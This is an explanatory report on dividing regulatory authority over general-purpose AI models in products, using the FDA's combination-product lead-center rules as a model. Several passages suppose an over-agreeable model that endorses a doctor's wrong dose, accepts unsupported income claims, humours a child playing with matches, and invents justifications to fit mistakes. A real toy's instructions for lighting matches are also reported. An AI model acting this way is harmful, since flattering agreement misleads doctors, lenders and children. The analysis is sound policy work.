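# Which regulator is responsible for a general-purpose AI model inside a regulated product

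## How one AI model comes under several regulators

A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, can do many kinds of task, and companies build it into many different products. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Older AI systems mostly did one job each. For example, a lender trained one model on past loans to predict defaults, and a medical supplier trained another on scans to find tumours. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) attribute the change to how developers train the newer models. A language model learns by filling in missing words across huge amounts of text, without being trained for a particular use. Other companies can then adapt it to lending, medicine or children's stories without rebuilding it from scratch.

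Most regulation applies to a particular use of a product. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare the general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. The rules for knives vary with their use: airports keep them out of aircraft cabins, hospitals count surgical blades so that none stays inside a patient, and youth camps set age limits. Unlike a knife maker, who cannot alter knives people already own, a model provider can change the model behind many products at once, because those products often reach it over the internet.

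### Three products, one model

Take three hypothetical products that run on the same model from the same company.

1. Hospital software that recommends medicine doses. A medical-software company makes it. The program reads a patient's weight, kidney results and other prescriptions and suggests a dose to the doctor. In the United States such software can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.
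2. A bank's credit assistant. A software firm sells the bank a tool that reads loan applications and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. Banking supervisors oversee the bank, and laws against discrimination in lending apply to its decisions.
3. A talking toy. A toy maker puts a microphone and a speaker into a stuffed animal, which sends the child's words to the model and speaks the reply. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has charge of toy safety.

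Suppose the model agrees too readily with whoever is talking to it. The dose software endorses a doctor's mistake, the credit assistant accepts an applicant's unsupported account of their income, and the toy goes along with a four-year-old who wants to play with matches. Three regulators would each see one of these events and judge it by their own rules, but the fault is in a model that none of the three product makers built.

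### From the model provider to the deployer

The model provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. The integrator builds the model into a product and sells that product, as the medical-software company, the bank's supplier and the toy maker do here. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished product, such as the hospital or the bank. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) adds fine-tuners, who train an existing model further on specialist data, and notes that one large company may fill several of these roles at once.

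The toy has no deployer, because the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that Teichmann analyses, defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must arrange human oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and stop using it if it proves dangerous. A family has no such duties, so only the toy maker has to monitor what the toy says.

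Each company controls something different. The provider holds the weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. It also does the safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The integrator decides what the product is for, writes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input) and connects outside data, such as a hospital's list of medicines. The deployer decides which staff use the product, on which patients or customers, and whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it.

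These areas of control overlap. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy of instructions. The provider's baseline rules come first and can't be overridden by anyone further down, followed by the integrator's system prompt and then the user's preferences. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, so a toy maker who writes "never discuss fire" may not know what other instructions the model has been given. An instruction also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve.

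Fine-tuning mixes the companies' contributions more thoroughly. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats it as joint production, in which the provider supplies the base model and computing power and the downstream firm supplies specialist data and expertise. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that a company that modifies a model can undo its safety training, sometimes by accident, and may know too little about the model to find the problem. The provider cannot predict every modification its customers will make.

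*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that providers generally have more technical expertise, while integrators and deployers better understand the setting where the AI is used. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each party can generally see only the components it manages. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a law that puts the whole burden on one party therefore makes that party liable for things it can neither know nor control.

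A provider may not know which products contain its model. The US consumer group PIRG tested how developers sign up for access to models, and Futurism reported the results in *Model Behavior*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models, or whether their product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots imitating an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes.

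Outside regulators also have little information about how AI companies are connected. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Among the 1,204 companies in the part of their map that covers models, the top 10% hold about 85% of the recorded ties. The search began from 36 large model providers, which inflates their apparent weight, and the map omits private deals. It still shows how indirect a connection can be. In one entry, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

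### Where the model ends and the system begins

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers of AI models and providers of AI systems, so a company's duties depend partly on where the model ends and the system begins. A model needs at least an interface for input and output before anyone can use it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found no consistent boundary. They propose defining a model as the trained weights and the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models, an interface, and whatever else the maker connects. The table applies these definitions to the usual parts and lists the company that typically controls each.

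| Part | Model or system? | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Model | Model provider |
| Add-on weights from fine-tuning | Model | Whoever does the fine-tuning |
| System prompt | System | Provider and integrator, at different levels |
| Connected data, such as a medicines list | System | Integrator or deployer |
| Filters on questions and answers | Usually system | Provider or integrator |

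Commercial language follows no such line. Providers often sell weights, filters and system prompts as one package and call the package a "model".

When the boundary is unclear, Sun and colleagues expect duties to fall on the wrong company, compliance work to be duplicated, and enforcement to have gaps. In the credit assistant example, a rule might require the bank's software supplier to remove bias from the model's weights, which the supplier usually cannot do. A rule might also make the model provider vouch for the bank's customer records, which it never sees.

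A criminal case in China depended on this distinction. AlienChat was a companion app that ran on another company's language model. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model was already capable of producing sexual content. The court held them responsible based on what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and safety settings. They have appealed.

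The parts were fairly easy to separate in the AlienChat case because the developers had not changed the model's weights. Wang and colleagues doubt that courts can usually do this. Under American product liability law, component suppliers are generally liable for an injury only if the component itself was defective or if they took a substantial part in building it into the product. This doctrine assumes that the component remains distinguishable afterwards. Once an integrator has fine-tuned a model and added prompts and data, nobody can cleanly determine which contribution produced a bad answer. Sun and colleagues' definition helps to establish who holds each part, but it cannot establish which part caused the harm, and they do not claim that it can.

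### What it means to be responsible

"Responsible for" a product can mean several things in law, because regulators have several separate powers:

- approval before sale, where the regulator examines a product and can keep it off the market
- access to information, such as test results and technical documents
- incident reports, which companies must file when something goes wrong
- recall, or an order to stop selling or correct a product
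- fines

One regulator need not hold every power over a model. Italy's data protection authority had no role in approving ChatGPT before its launch, yet in 2023 it restricted the service over its handling of personal data, and it later fined OpenAI €15 million. A regulator's order can also affect one layer of a system but not another. Sun and colleagues point out that the Italian restriction applied to the service, while the disputed data had already shaped the model's weights. OpenAI restored access after adding disclosures and user rights, and never said publicly whether it had removed the data.

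Authority over AI toys is even more scattered. In March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate how Mattel and other companies market these toys. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* records an appeal to the CPSC as well. New York has passed a law banning toys with built-in AI chatbots, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026).

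Companies can also cut off a product's access to a model or stop selling it, but these steps are weaker than a recall. In November 2025 PIRG reported that a teddy bear called Kumma had explained how to find and light matches, and OpenAI suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, for breaking OpenAI's policies (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). A year later Amazon took down its listings for most AI chatbot toys (LAist, *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns*, 2026). A suspended toy maker can look for another model provider, and removing a listing doesn't recall toys already sold.

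### Regulators for one sector and regulators for AI

A sector regulator oversees one kind of product or industry, such as medical devices or banking. A general AI regulator has authority over AI in any industry. The European Union has both. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while other authorities check finished products.

Wang and colleagues would rely mainly on rules for particular uses, because a children's story and a legal brief raise different concerns. Rules that apply regardless of use must be based mostly on technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. The AI Act, for example, places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Wang and colleagues consider such rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

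This seems right for the dose software, since nobody can judge a dose without knowing the medicine and the patient. It is less convincing for the over-agreeable model. If the FDA found the fault in the dose software and the medical-software company patched around it, the credit assistant and the toy would still have the fault. Only the provider can correct the model's weights. Wang and colleagues accept that providers should not escape responsibility, and Williams and colleagues expect that some regulation of providers will be necessary, even to deal with risks that other companies create by modifying a model.

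With authority split in this way, three things can go wrong.

A jurisdictional gap is a risk that no regulator has the power or duty to examine. Peter A Feldman, acting chairman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, told the industry's Toy Fair that the agency is "not a content regulator" and cannot evaluate emotional or psychological harm. The risk that a toy's talk will distress a child therefore falls into a gap unless another body's remit covers it.

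Duplicative review occurs when two regulators, or two laws, require proof of the same thing. For example, the maker of the dose software might have to prove that the software is accurate under medical-device law and again under a general AI law.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a product, its description or a company's structure so that an easier regulator or rule applies. For example, when EU rules singled out crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also change a plant's genes but which the rules treated differently.

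### Why the FDA's experience is useful

American regulators faced a version of this problem long before general-purpose models existed. A combination product, such as a syringe sold already filled with medicine, combines a drug, device or biological product with at least one of the other two. Different centers within the FDA review drugs, devices and biological products under different rules. Since 1990, the agency has had to assign each combination product a lead center. It now chooses that center by the product's primary mode of action, which is the action expected to contribute most to the intended treatment.

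The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew lessons from the FDA's regulation of medical devices for each layer of the foundation-model supply chain. The FDA's experience with combination products is more relevant to dividing authority, because it includes decades of decisions about which center leads, what the other reviewers contribute, and how a supplier can show the agency confidential information without showing it to the company that uses its part. But the FDA can settle disputes between its own centers, whereas the regulators of the three products (the FDA, a banking supervisor and the CPSC) have no common superior to assign cases among them.

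## How the FDA chooses a lead reviewer for combined products

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. Some stents are coated with medicine that they release slowly to stop new tissue from blocking the artery again. The tube is a device and the coating is a drug, so before anyone examines the stent, the FDA has to choose which of its centers will lead the review.

Three centers review medical products, and they ask for different kinds of evidence. Schillinger (2005), in *The Office of Combination Products*, describes what each of them does:

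| Center | What it reviews | What a company usually has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs (Center for Drug Evaluation and Research) | Drugs and, since 2003, many biological medicines such as antibodies | Trials in people showing that the drug is safe and effective |
| Devices (Center for Devices and Radiological Health) | Devices, from bandages to pacemakers | That the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one or, for riskier devices, direct evidence of safety and effectiveness |
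| Biologics (Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research) | Vaccines, blood products, cell and gene therapies | That the product is safe, pure and potent |

The choice of lead reviewer matters a good deal to a company. Between 1976 and 1991, companies sought to bring more than 98% of new devices to market by comparing them with older devices. A new medicine, however, needs trials in people unless it copies one the FDA has already approved.

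### Case by case until 1990

The 1938 law from which the FDA draws most of its powers defined drugs and devices so that nothing could be both. Congress strengthened device regulation in 1976 but again did not provide for products that combined the two. Officials decided how to handle these products case by case. In 1979, the FDA gave its biologics bureau the lead on devices that process or administer biological products. Schillinger finds that by 1989 the agency generally treated a device combined with a drug as a device, as long as the drug was used as approved.

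A test's lead reviewer could change when people began to use the test differently. In 1990 the FDA stopped regulating tests for hepatitis B core antibodies as devices and began regulating them as biological products, because they were now used mainly to screen blood for transfusion.

In 1982, the bureaus responsible for biological products, medical devices and radiological health tried to bring order to this by signing an agreement that divided up the oversight of devices. But the FDA kept reorganizing its bureaus, merging drugs and biologics that same year and separating them again in 1988.

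Manufacturers complained of delays, and in 1990 a Senate committee agreed that existing law made it hard to tell who should regulate a combined product. Congress was already examining medical devices that year, after the failure of the Björk-Shiley heart valve, which the FDA had approved.

### Congress requires a lead center

In August 1990 Senator Edward Kennedy and four colleagues introduced a bill that would have required the FDA to identify a combined product's "primary mode of action" and classify every part of the product accordingly when deciding on approval. If the coated stent worked primarily as a device, the FDA would have had to review the drug coating under device law too.

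By October the Senate committee had softened the text so that the primary mode of action determined only which center had "primary jurisdiction". The FDA could draw on any of its other staff to make sure the review was adequate. Congress adopted this version in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, and it is now section 503(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The committee added that companies would still have to provide the same level of evidence on safety and effectiveness for each part of the product.

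Kennedy's draft would have determined both who reviews the product and which law applies to it. The Act determined only who reviews it, using a test that Congress did not define.

The Act also loosened the definition of a device. From 1976, a device could not achieve any of its principal purposes through chemical action in or on the body. After 1990, the restriction covered only its primary purposes, so a product with some drug-like action could still be a device.

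### Agreements between centers and requests from companies

The FDA had a year to put the Act into practice. In November 1991 it issued regulations, now *21 CFR Part 3* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which define a combination product quite broadly. The definition covers:

- parts joined into one product, such as the coated stent or a syringe filled with medicine
- separate items in one package, such as a first-aid kit with bandages and antibiotic ointment
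- a separately packaged item whose label ties it to one particular approved product, where the treatment requires both and the approved product's label would have to change
- separately packaged items that are both still under investigation and whose labels tie them to each other.

A drug that works only when a laser activates it can fall under the definition of a combination product even if the drug and the laser are packaged separately. Schillinger reads this as a decision to look beyond physical closeness to how medical staff use products together.

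The three centers also signed new agreements in 1991 that assigned familiar kinds of product in advance. A device that contains a drug but works mainly as a device went to the devices center. A prefilled device whose main purpose is to deliver a drug went to the drugs center. The biologics center kept HIV test kits and equipment for collecting and processing blood. These agreements do not bind the FDA. They describe broad groups of products as they existed in 1991, and the agency later acknowledged that they left out many kinds of combination product developed since.

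If the agreements do not cover a product, the company files a request for designation of no more than 15 pages, including attachments. In it, the company describes the product and every known way it acts, identifies the most important of these, and recommends a lead center. The FDA checks within five working days that the request is complete, and must then answer within 60 days of the filing date.

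If the FDA misses the 60-day limit, the company's recommendation stands. Congress wrote this default into the U.S. Code in 1997, so the agency could not remove it by changing its own regulations.

The default protects a company from indecision at the FDA, but it also means the company may get its preferred center without anyone at the agency having agreed. The FDA then has little room to correct a mistake, because the U.S. Code lets it change an assignment only with the company's written consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence. The FDA's regulations also allow a change for "other compelling reasons", but a regulation cannot override the statute.

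A company that disagrees with the FDA's decision has 15 days to ask for reconsideration, in no more than five pages and with no new information. The FDA then has 15 days to reply.

### An office to make the assignments

Under the 1991 regulations, the FDA's ombudsman decided these requests. In 2002 Congress ordered the agency to create a dedicated office within the Office of the Commissioner, who heads the FDA. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Combination Products*, the agency established the Office of Combination Products on 24 December that year.

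The FDA's Office of Combination Products assigns each combination product to a center and oversees reviews that involve more than one center, where consultation can cause delay. It must also ensure that the agency regulates similar products consistently once they are on sale. The FDA's *RFD Process* explains that the office may have to decide whether any medical product whose status is in doubt is a drug, a device or a biological product. Companies can ask for an informal opinion, which does not bind the agency.

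The office does not review products itself, and its power over the centers is limited. A company that thinks a review is taking too long can take the dispute to the office. If the dispute is about the science, the company must first go through the lead center's procedure. It can then appeal to the Commissioner, who must consult the office's director.

### The 2005 rule

For almost fifteen years the FDA assigned products by a test that neither Congress nor the agency had defined. Close cases depended on fine distinctions, and two slightly different products could go to different centers for reasons outsiders found hard to follow. After two public hearings and a workshop, the FDA proposed a definition in 2004. Seventeen parties commented, most of them favourably, and the FDA published the final rule in the Federal Register (2005).

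The FDA reviewed the great majority of its earlier assignments and found that the new definition would not have changed them. The rule therefore did little for companies that thought the agency had been choosing the wrong centers, but it helped those that wanted to predict which center the agency would choose.

The FDA starts with each constituent part's mode of action, which is the way it achieves an intended therapeutic effect. "Therapeutic" here also includes diagnosing and preventing disease, and affecting the structure or functions of the body.

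The FDA classifies each part of a combined product by its mode of action, checking the categories in a fixed order. A part has a biological mode of action if it works through a biological substance, such as a vaccine or a blood component. Otherwise, it has a device mode of action if it meets the definition of a device and achieves its primary purposes without chemical action in or on the body and without being metabolised. A part that fits neither description but meets the legal definition of a drug has a drug mode of action. The FDA checks for drugs last because their legal definition is broad enough to include devices and biological products, so nearly every part would otherwise count as a drug.

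The FDA then looks for the primary mode of action, the single mode expected to make "the greatest contribution to the overall intended therapeutic effects" of the product. It considers what the whole product is for, what each part is supposed to achieve and how long each part keeps contributing, along with any data from the company or the scientific literature. The 2004 proposal did not include the word "intended", which the FDA added after commenters argued that the product's purpose should guide the analysis.

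Sometimes the FDA cannot identify the primary mode of action with "reasonable certainty". In reply to a commenter, the FDA said this standard is met when knowledgeable experts do not doubt which action is primary, given the information available at the time of the assignment. Companies often ask for an assignment early in development, when neither they nor the FDA may know enough to say which part will contribute most to the product's intended effect. In other cases both understand the product well, but its two actions are independent and neither is subordinate to the other.

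For these products the FDA asks two further questions, in this order:

1. Does a center already regulate combination products that raise similar questions of safety and effectiveness, considering each product as a whole? If so, that center leads.
2. If no center does, which one has the most expertise on the most significant questions of safety and effectiveness that this product raises?

To judge which questions are most significant, the FDA may ask whether the device has a novel or complex design, whether the drug is a new molecule, and whether the drug's effective dose is close to a harmful one. It may also ask whether either part is already approved. The agency declined to rank these considerations or to treat risk as always decisive.

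### Stents, discs and contact lenses

The FDA worked through 11 hypothetical products to show how it would apply the rule. For two of them, the first stage is enough to choose the lead center. The drug-coated stent goes to the devices center, because the tube keeps the artery open and the drug plays a supporting role. The second product is a disc that a surgeon implants at the site of a tumour, where it slowly releases chemotherapy. The disc has a device mode of action, but the drug prevents the tumour from returning, so the drugs center leads.

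Both products are solid objects that release a drug inside the body. An uncoated stent would still hold the artery open, but a disc without chemotherapy would do nothing for the patient.

In harder cases, the FDA can use evidence about each part separately to decide. One of its examples is an implant that blocks the blood supply to a tumour and is coated with chemotherapy. The FDA supposed that studies had found the blockage alone much more effective than the drug alone, so it gave the lead to the devices center. It added that the same kind of implant might count primarily as a drug if the company used it for another condition or coated it with a different medicine.

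The FDA cannot identify a primary mode of action for a contact lens that corrects vision and also releases a drug for glaucoma, an eye disease, because the two functions are independent of each other. It therefore turns to the first of its two further questions. The devices center regulates lenses and the drugs center regulates glaucoma medicines, but in the example neither has dealt with a product that does both, so this question does not determine which center leads the review.

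The drugs center wins on the second question because the lens raises fairly routine issues, while the drug raises more significant ones about its composition, manufacture and performance in patients. The drugs center also has experience with other medicines delivered by contact lens.

The FDA then imagined a second company coming later with an identical lens. The lens's primary mode of action is still unclear, but the drugs center now regulates a similar product, so the second lens goes there by precedent, without another comparison of the centers' expertise.

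The devices center can still lead when a product's drug and device actions are independent. The FDA's last example is an implant that stabilises a fractured vertebra in a cancer patient and also releases a painkiller over a long period. The agency judged that the most significant questions concerned the implant's strength, wear and performance. It would therefore give the lead to the devices center, which would consult the drugs center about the painkiller.

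These examples clarify the rule but leave much to judgment. In the glaucoma case, the drugs center's experience with other medicated lenses was not similar enough to settle the matter at the first question, but it counted in the center's favour at the second. One commenter wanted the FDA to withdraw the rule, arguing that it did not adequately explain how the agency would recognise "similar" or "most significant" questions. In response, the FDA pointed to its examples and to the summaries of past decisions on its website.

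Precedent also gives a lot of weight to the first decision in a new field. The FDA encourages companies to request an assignment early, when evidence about the product may be thin. The rule's wording then favors sending later products of the same kind to the same center, even if the first company got its preferred center only because the FDA didn't decide within 60 days.

The FDA first asks which part of the product does the most for the patient. It considers which part is hardest to evaluate only if the first answer is unclear and no precedent exists. The devices center would therefore lead the review of a stent coated with an entirely new drug if the stent itself made the greater contribution, even if the drug was harder to evaluate.

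If regulators applied the same order to the hospital's dose software, they would start from what the software does for patients and choose a medical regulator to lead. The model's tendency to agree with its user might be the most serious risk and the one that medical reviewers know least about, but it would not affect that choice.

### What the assignment leaves open

Several commenters assumed that the choice of center would also determine the legal requirements. One argued that the FDA should use the primary mode of action to decide which legal powers to apply to the whole product. That commenter thought a product without a clear primary mode of action would need two applications and two approvals.

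The FDA rejected both ideas. It read the 1990 Act as determining who is responsible for a combination product, without addressing which legal powers they must use. After the assignment, the agency decides whether one application is enough and what kind it should be. For the same reason, it declined to settle in this rule which manufacturing standards apply, how companies should report injuries or how long reviews should take. It dealt with manufacturing standards and safety reports in later rules.

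The lead center strongly influences which type of application a company files. The FDA says that a single application is generally sufficient, and that it is typically the type used for the part that supplies the primary mode of action. The maker of the coated stent would normally file a device application, which must still include the evidence on the drug. The devices center can ask drug reviewers to assess that evidence. A company may also file separate applications for the parts if the FDA permits it.

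Because the FDA assigns a lead reviewer separately from deciding which legal requirements apply, a company can learn early which reviewers to talk to, before anyone has worked out everything it will need to prove. The drawback is that the company learns less about those requirements from the assignment than it might hope.

### The Cures Act and the office today

Congress rewrote much of section 503(g) in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, adding a definition of primary mode of action that closely follows the FDA's own. The FDA must also review a combination product under a single application "whenever appropriate", but companies can still file separate applications unless the agency determines that a single one is necessary.

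Under one amendment, the FDA may no longer conclude that a product is primarily a drug or a biological product solely because it has some chemical action in or on the body. Without this limit, a trace of chemical activity might have been enough to take the lead review away from the devices center. Companies have also contested the boundary between drugs and devices in court.

A company that disagrees with the FDA's finding can now demand a written explanation that refers to the scientific evidence. It can also propose studies of how much the chemical action matters. The agency and the company then have up to 90 days to try to agree on the design. If the company carries out the studies, the FDA must consider the results. The original finding stands in the meantime.

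Other changes apply after the FDA has assigned a lead reviewer. A company can request a meeting, which the FDA must hold within 75 days, and can get a written agreement on matters such as the standard for approval and how later modifications will be treated. The agreement holds unless both sides consent to change it or senior officials find a good enough scientific or public health reason to depart from it. If part of the product is already approved, the FDA may ask only for the additional evidence it needs, including evidence on the risks and benefits added by the combination.

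The Act also requires the lead center to name a contact person for the company. The lead center's statements to the company generally count as coming from every center involved in the review. This seems to be one of the more useful changes, because a company gains little from having a lead reviewer if the consulting center can contradict it.

The FDA's regulations have changed less than the statute. *Product Jurisdiction* (FDA, 2018) proposed amending them, but the assignment rule in force in June 2026 was still the 2005 text (eCFR, *Designated agency component*). The regulations also still refer companies to the 1991 agreements.

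Pink Sheet's *Draft FDA Reorganization Would Unite All Product Centers* described a 2025 plan to merge all of the FDA's product reviewers into one office. The merger had not happened by early 2026, when an FDA organisation chart still showed separate centers for drugs, devices and biological products.

In July 2026 the FDA announced a more limited reorganisation, to take effect on 1 October. NOTUS's *The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes* reported that the centers would lose their own personnel, finance and information technology staff. Field inspectors would stop specialising and work across several industries. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, linked the plan to the previous year's staffing cuts.

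Even if the FDA merged its centers fully, it would still need to choose a lead. Section 503(g) allows it to assign a product to a center or to an "alternative organizational component", so a merged agency would presumably have to choose between divisions instead. The drugs center already reviews many biological medicines, yet a product that combines a drug with one of them is still a combination product, which the Office of Combination Products oversees.

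### Products with two uses and general-purpose devices

Two of the FDA's answers to commenters in 2005 bear directly on components that can serve many purposes.

The first concerned new uses for an existing product. Since the primary mode of action depends on what the product is intended to do, the FDA accepted that a product with two uses might go to a different center for each. It promised only to "strive to minimize the impact". The tumour implant, for example, might be physically the same in both uses, but the blockage could provide most of the therapeutic effect against one disease and the drug most of it against another.

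Another commenter said that a company might sell one delivery device for use with several drugs, and that a different division of the drugs center might review each pairing. The divisions could then impose confusing or conflicting requirements for testing or labelling the device. The FDA replied that the statute required it to assign products by their primary mode of action, and that its procedure for consultation between centers would help keep the divisions' approaches uniform.

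This difficulty would be much larger with a general-purpose model. Under a test based on each product's purpose, the dose software, the credit assistant and the toy would each go to a different regulator, and the three regulators have no such procedure for keeping their demands on the model consistent.

The second answer concerned general-purpose devices for delivering drugs, such as an empty syringe. The FDA explained that these are typically not combination products, because the maker has not joined the syringe to a particular drug or packaged the two together, and neither is labeled for use with the other. The agency regulates the syringe as a device.

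Much more complex equipment can also be an ordinary device. Commenters asked about closed-loop insulin systems, which adjust a patient's dose automatically, and about catheters that deliver clot-dissolving drugs while physically breaking up the clot. The FDA answered that both could be ordinary devices, as long as the maker supplied them without the drug and the drug's label did not have to change.

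This distinction still matters to drug companies. RAPS's *More drugmakers look to standalone medical devices for combo products* covered a panel at an industry meeting on drugmakers that want to develop standalone devices for use with their medicines. The panel advised the companies to approach the health authorities early.

Like the empty syringe, a general-purpose model comes from its provider without being tied to any one product. Building it into the dose software would not create a combination product either, because the software is a device that advises on many medicines and contains no drug or biological product. Under section 503(g), the model would therefore have no lead center of its own, and the devices center would deal with it, if at all, as one component of the software.

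The FDA regulates an empty syringe as a device because its maker sells it for a medical purpose, and the agency can examine it whether or not a drug company ever uses it. A model provider that offers its model for writing, programming and conversation has not declared a medical purpose, so it may have no product regulator until an integrator declares one.

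## Intended use, and the products no regulator examines

A sector regulator's authority over a product usually depends on what the maker offers it for. The FDA regulates a lamp as a medical device if it is sold to treat winter depression, but not if it is sold for reading. US law defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, including a component, that is intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, among other criteria.

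The FDA doesn't have to accept a company's account of this intended use. Its regulations define intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Their statements can show that intent, but so can the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

The FDA wrote in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its digital health advisers, that developers generally do not intend general-purpose models to be medical devices, though a product built on one may be a device. The maker of the dose software may therefore have to prove to the FDA that its doses are safe, while the model's provider does not. The legal definition of a device covers components, but only if they also have a medical purpose.

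Generative models make intended use harder to determine, because their answers can go beyond what the company intended. The FDA's example is an app that tells people whether a herb is known to interact with a drug. The agency considers such an app low-risk and generally doesn't regulate it. A version built on a generative model might also recommend a different herb or drug, which is treatment advice. Similarly, a program meant to summarise a doctor's appointment might insert a diagnosis that the doctor never made.

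### Software that advises doctors

Even software with a medical purpose can fall outside the FDA's authority. In the Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including hospital administration programs, patient records and some programs that advise health professionals. The last kind, called clinical decision support, is excluded only if it meets four criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the FDA issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The table applies the criteria to the dose software.

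| To be excluded, the software must | The dose software |
|---|---|
| not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Passes if it reads a single kidney result from the patient's record, but fails if it analyses continuous glucose readings |
| display or analyse medical information | Passes, since it uses weight, test results and prescriptions |
| support a health professional's decision without directing it | Passes if it lists several suitable doses, but fails if it gives only one |
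| let the professional review the basis for the advice independently | Depends on what it shows the doctor, and on how urgent the decision is |

The FDA relaxed its approach to the third criterion in January 2026. A program that gives a single recommendation still fails that criterion and is still a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other three criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

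This policy of not enforcing the rules is called enforcement discretion. The FDA can end it by changing its guidance, but it can regulate excluded software as a device only if the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds, after notice and public comment, that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought it unusual that the FDA had made changes of this size without first asking for public comment.

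The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. An official said at a public briefing in March that software using a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its advice, as recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The agency recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, and on what data. It also considers how much time the doctor has, because people under pressure are more likely to follow a computer's suggestion without checking it.

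An over-agreeable model could undermine this safeguard. If a doctor proposes a wrong dose, the model may endorse it and add a fluent justification. The doctor can then review the model's reasons, but the model may have produced them to fit the mistake.

This exclusion does not cover software for patients and their carers. A program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from meals and blood sugar is a device, partly because its user is not a health professional.

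### Wellness products

Congress also excluded software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to disease. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the exclusion covers only software. For other wellness products, such as wristbands, the FDA uses enforcement discretion under a policy it also revised on 6 January.

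According to Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, the policy covers two kinds of purpose. A product may promote general health without mentioning any disease, or it may refer to a chronic disease if healthy habits are well established to help with it.

The revised policy expressly includes wearable products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or similar measurements without piercing the skin. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions, including that the measurements must serve only wellness purposes, must not guide medical treatment, and must not imitate values used in clinics unless the company has validated them. Faegre Drinker (2026) adds that the label, instructions and advertising must all match the wellness purpose. The product may suggest that the wearer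 see a professional, as long as it does not name a disease or a diagnostic threshold.

A company can therefore sell a wristband that estimates blood pressure to help people see how exercise affects them. If it advertises the same estimate as a warning of hypertension, the wristband becomes a device that the FDA is likely to regulate.

A general-purpose chatbot is not subject to FDA review because its provider has not offered it for a medical purpose, a question that comes before these exclusions. The exclusions would not cover it anyway, since its provider does not offer it solely for healthy living and most of its users are not health professionals.

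### Claims, names and disclaimers

Because regulation depends so much on a product's intended purpose, companies word their claims carefully, and regulators don't rely on that wording alone. The National Law Review described an FDA letter about a consumer product whose maker presented it as a wellness aid but promised "medical grade" insights, which pointed to a medical purpose.

British law also relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown in its labels, instructions and promotional material. At a workshop the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held in February 2026, regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives discussed how to apply this idea to products that use language models. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not the agency's policy.

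The participants examined two real products close to the boundary:

- TORTUS listens to medical consultations and writes up the notes. Its maker has registered it in the lowest-risk class of medical device. The participants discussed when such a program stops documenting the doctor's decisions and starts contributing to them.
- Nu is a health coach from the online healthcare company Numan, which treats it as a wellness tool. Numan plans to have it explain customers' blood test results. The participants thought that using a person's own medical data in this way could bring Nu close to being a device.

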